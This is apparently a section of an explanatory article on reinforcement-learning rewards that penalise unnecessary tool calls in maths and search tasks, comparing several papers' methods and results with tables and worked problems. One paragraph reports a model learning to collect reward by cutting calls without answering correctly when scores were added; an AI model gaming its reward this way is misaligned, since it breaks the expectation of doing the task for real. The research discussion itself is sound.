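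Counting tool calls can miss part of what a model learns. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge images. Training reduced the harm from tool calls more reliably than it produced lasting gains on problems the models failed without the tool. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool didn't change this pattern.

### A price of 0.05 per call

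To reduce unnecessary calls, Zeng and colleagues continued training with the reward mentioned earlier, which they call balanced. A right answer earns 1, minus 0.05 for each tool call, and a wrong answer earns −1.

Suppose one correct solution uses one tool call and another uses six. An outcome-only reward scores both 1, while the balanced reward scores them 0.95 and 0.70. If the group also contains two wrong answers, the average balanced reward is about −0.09. Both correct solutions score above that average, so training reinforces both, and it reinforces the shorter one more. Even a correct answer with 16 calls, the maximum, earns 0.20, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

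The table shows accuracy, with the average number of calls per problem in brackets.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome-only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, balanced | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, outcome-only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, balanced | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

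The 7B model's average number of calls across the three tests fell from 5.1 to 1.7. Zeng and colleagues report a fall from 2.8 to 1.1 for the 32B model, but the figures in the table average 2.6 before the change. Average accuracy barely changed for either model.

On AIME 2024, the 7B model lost 4.2 points. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, that is 10 fewer correct answers out of 240, which could be chance. The GSM8K result is clearer. The model stopped making most of its calls and lost no accuracy, so the balanced model didn't need those calls. The earlier model may have needed some of them, because the balanced model had received additional training.

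Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of attempts per group and the randomness of the model's output. The resulting 7B models averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls, hardly fewer than the model trained with the outcome-only reward. These figures look like those of models trained without a penalty, although the paper presents the experiment as a test of the balanced reward. If the penalty was applied, the figures contradict the main result.

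### Preferring few calls to many

Zeng and colleagues also tried preference training. They sampled 1,024 attempts at each question in GSM8K's training set. From these they made pairs that contrast a right solution using zero or one call with one that used the tool excessively on the same question. Training then minimizes

−log σ(β(h₁ − h₂)),

where h₁ and h₂ measure how much more likely the few-call and many-call solutions have become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The function σ is the same as in a linear probe, and β was 0.05. The expression gets smaller as the model comes to favour the few-call solution.

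| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% (2.2) | 43.3% (1.9) | 26.7% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B, preference training | 89.6% (1.6) | 33.3% (1.4) | 33.3% (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B | 87.3% (2.5) | 50.0% (3.1) | 36.7% (3.1) |
| ReTool-32B, preference training | 94.2% (0.5) | 53.3% (1.2) | 43.3% (2.5) |

ReTool-32B improved on all three tests with fewer calls. Its calls fell by 82.8% across all the problems, most of which are from GSM8K. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by 22.7% overall, but it lost 10 points on AIME 2024 and made more calls than before on AIME 2025. Its average accuracy over the three tests stayed at 52%.

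The pairs show the model which solution used fewer calls, but not which questions needed a tool. ReTool-32B still became more selective. Before the training, it made almost as many calls on GSM8K as on AIME 2025, and afterwards it made one-fifth as many. The interpreter had begun to hurt when unaided accuracy rose above about 80% for Qwen3-8B and 90% for ReTool-32B. After the training, those thresholds were 95% and 100%.

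### Teaching a reason for each step

Qian and colleagues trained models by imitation to recognize when to call a tool. Their training data, SMART-ER, covers mathematics, current facts and questions that depend on a user's preferences. GPT-4o split each question into steps and labelled each step as needing a tool or not, with hints from the original answers. The researchers discarded questions whose steps all had the same label. GPT-4o then added a sentence explaining why each step did or didn't need a tool. In mathematics, 13% of the steps used a tool.

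The paper reports 24% fewer tool calls and a 37% improvement in performance, measured against different baselines. The reduction in tool calls is relative to the same models when a prompt offered them tools, rather than the trained versions. The improvement in performance is relative to the best untrained or differently trained version of each model, which sometimes had no tools.

Both figures are averages of relative changes that varied widely between subjects. On average, calls fell by 65% in mathematics and 40% for current facts, but rose by 33% for questions about preferences, where the model often needs to ask the user. The 37% figure averages five measures of performance, three of which concern preferences. In mathematics, the average gain over the best baseline was only 1.2 percentage points.

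| Model | No tools | Tools offered | After SMART training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.25% | 13.25% (3.90) | 22.75% (0.60) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.00% | 51.00% (1.93) | 54.75% (0.88) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 47.00% | 46.00% (2.35) | 49.50% (0.82) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 72.25% | 76.00% (1.55) | 69.75% (0.79) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.00% | 67.50% (3.53) | 72.50% (0.94) |

Four of the five models solved more of the 400 mathematics problems with far fewer tool calls. Mistral-Small, the only one that had benefited from tools, lost 6.25 points and scored lower than it had without them.

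One weakness is that every model learned from the same labels, although the models differ widely in what they can do without tools. After training, Mistral-7B called tools less often than Llama-3.1-70B, despite being far worse at the problems. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating what a model knows and then training it on those estimates, and reports significantly less unnecessary tool use.

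A model can also make fewer tool calls overall but still make needless ones on about as many questions. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's calls fell by more than half, but its tool overuse rate, the share of questions with at least one needless call, hardly changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. The model therefore mostly cut second and third calls on the same problem. On GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data, the rate did fall, from 66.2% to 37.8%, with almost no change in accuracy.

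### Penalties that depend on the problem

A fixed price per call ignores how many calls a problem needs. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, compare each solution with n, the fewest calls in any right solution to the same problem so far. When n is at least 1, a right answer with m calls earns

sin(πm/(m + n)).

If the best solution to a problem used one call, a correct solution earns 1 for one call, 0.87 for two, and 0.71 for three. A separate formula covers problems that the model has solved without any calls. In the mathematics experiments, this formula gave 0.81 for one call and 0.50 for three. A wrong answer earns 0 because the researchers multiply the score for calls by the score for correctness. When they added the two scores instead, the model learned to collect reward by making fewer calls without getting the right answer.

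The method's best-known result, a 68.3% cut in calls, comes from answering factual questions with a search tool. In mathematics, a 7B model's calls on AIME 2024 fell from 2.1 to 0.7 with accuracy unchanged at 36.7%. On AIME 2025, its calls fell from 2.1 to 0.8 and its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. A 1.5B model made half as many calls and solved one fewer problem on each test.

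One weakness of comparing with the best solution so far is that a single lucky guess without a tool sets n to 0, and every later tool call on that problem lowers the reward.

*AdaTIR* penalizes tool calls only in correct answers to easier problems, which are those the model solves in more than 20% of its attempts. This is a low threshold, and the model has the tool during these attempts, so a problem it can solve only with the tool also counts as easier. The penalty for one call is already 38% of the penalty for four calls, the maximum.

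The paper also addresses a side effect of comparing attempts within a group. If all the answers are right, their scores differ only because of the number of calls. Suppose two solutions score 0.95 and two score 0.70 under Zeng and colleagues' call penalties. The average is 0.825, so training makes the solutions with more calls less likely, although they are right. The algorithm that Zeng and colleagues used skips such groups. *AdaTIR* keeps them but limits the penalty. Training then always makes a right answer more likely if the group also contains wrong answers, and at most slightly less likely if all the answers are right. Without the limit, one training run became unstable after about 1,100 steps.

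| 7B model | Outcome-only | *AdaTIR* |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0% (0.83) | 92.8% (0.02) |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% (1.44) | 72.3% (1.02) |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% (2.02) | 37.1% (1.45) |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1% (2.01) | 27.3% (1.57) |

Calls almost disappeared on GSM8K and fell by 22% to 29% on the competitions, which is the pattern a difficulty-based penalty should produce.

In *CARE-PO* (November 2026), Ye, Yao and colleagues gave each task its own budget before training. They first examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a test of long tasks that involve web search, files and code. By their count, 82.8% of the attempts included a call that the model could have dropped or merged with another, and 68.0% of all calls were removable.

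To set a budget, another model reduces a successful solution to its essential steps and counts them. The score for a right answer is then

1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − u),

where tanh keeps the adjustment between −0.5 and 0.5. The cost u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the necessary evidence that the model never collected. Repeated calls count double. With a budget of five and all the evidence, a right answer earns 1.19 after three calls, 1.00 after five and 0.62 after ten. A right answer with no calls and no evidence earns only 1.00, so guessing brings no bonus.

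This protects against models drifting toward making no calls at all, as a 27B model did when Ye and colleagues trained it with a more conventional reward for efficiency. Their method avoided this at all three model sizes they tested. They also varied the penalty for each call during training according to a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt, so users can later choose between fewer calls and greater capability. On GAIA, the method raised the success rate and reduced calls in five of the six combinations of model size and effort. On four other sets of questions, the 9B model made fewer calls but also succeeded less often.

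### Fewer calls or simpler methods

Most of these penalties depend only on the number of tool calls, not on the method. A model that maximizes (x + y)²/(x² + y²) by simplifying the formula gets the same reward as one that works through all the calculus by hand, provided both answer 2.

Simpler methods can still win if they are more reliable. With the made-up accuracies from the section on when a call is worth making, and Zeng and colleagues' balanced reward, the average scores are:

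| Route | Chance of a right answer | Calls | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the formula | 96% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Do the calculus with an equation solver | 90% | 4 | 0.62 |
| Do the calculus by hand | 65% | 0 | 0.30 |

Reinforcement learning would favour simplification only if the model sometimes tries it, because training can't strengthen a solution that never appears among the attempts. If the model tries only the two calculus routes, the result depends on the penalty for each tool call. At 0.05 per call, using the solver scores higher on average. Above about 0.14, calculus by hand scores higher, and training would push accuracy from 90% toward 65%.

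*CARE-PO* comes closer to comparing a long solution with a short one, because it bases its budget on a shortened solution. But it produces that solution by removing steps from an existing one, without trying a different method.

In *ToolSciVer* (2026), where models check scientific claims against figures and tables, adding Wang and colleagues' penalty cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and the average response from 2,760 tokens to 1,362. Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on both tests. Wang and colleagues also report shorter responses during training with a search tool. These results suggest that the models did not replace calls with long written calculations, which should have made their responses longer. But neither result is from mathematics, where a model can more easily do a tool's work in writing.

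Replacing tool calls with more writing isn't always a fault. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reasoned longer before acting made fewer calls and performed better overall. Over 70% of their calls succeeded, a much higher rate than for models that reasoned briefly and called tools often.

*AdaTIR* reports the most direct evidence from mathematics, and the results are mixed. With tools disabled, its model scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained with an outcome-only reward, so the penalty seems to have improved unaided reasoning. But among the problems that only one of the two models failed, the share of failures due to not using a tool rose from 32.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K and from 8.1% to 26.5% on AIME.

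In one of those AIME problems, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens, and whoever takes the last one wins. The problem asks how many starting numbers up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. The trained model worked through small cases by hand and wrongly decided that a player facing 3 tokens loses, when that player can win by taking one and leaving 2. It concluded that the player to move loses only from multiples of 5, but then counted the numbers that aren't multiples of 5 and got 1,620. A short program would have found the correct answer of 809, which counts the multiples of 5 and the numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

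The paper's other examples show different kinds of change. In one, a candle burns 2 centimetres an hour for four hours. The model trained with an outcome-only reward calculated 8 centimetres, then ran Python to confirm it. The *AdaTIR* model used the same method but skipped the Python call. In another problem, the outcome-only model's symbolic solver returned an error and the model moved on to an irrelevant search, while the *AdaTIR* model reached the answer by direct algebra. Of the examples, this one comes closest to showing a model learning a simpler method.

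A third problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read downwards as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The first model misinterpreted the column condition, ran three programs and answered 0. The *AdaTIR* model interpreted the problem correctly and ran only one program, which tested all one million grids and found 45 that work. It made fewer calls but still used brute force where a short argument is enough. The digits in each column must add up to 9, so if the top row's digits add up to s, the bottom row's add up to 27 − s. The column condition then gives 10s + (27 − s) = 99, so s = 8, and there are 45 ways to choose three digits that add up to 8.
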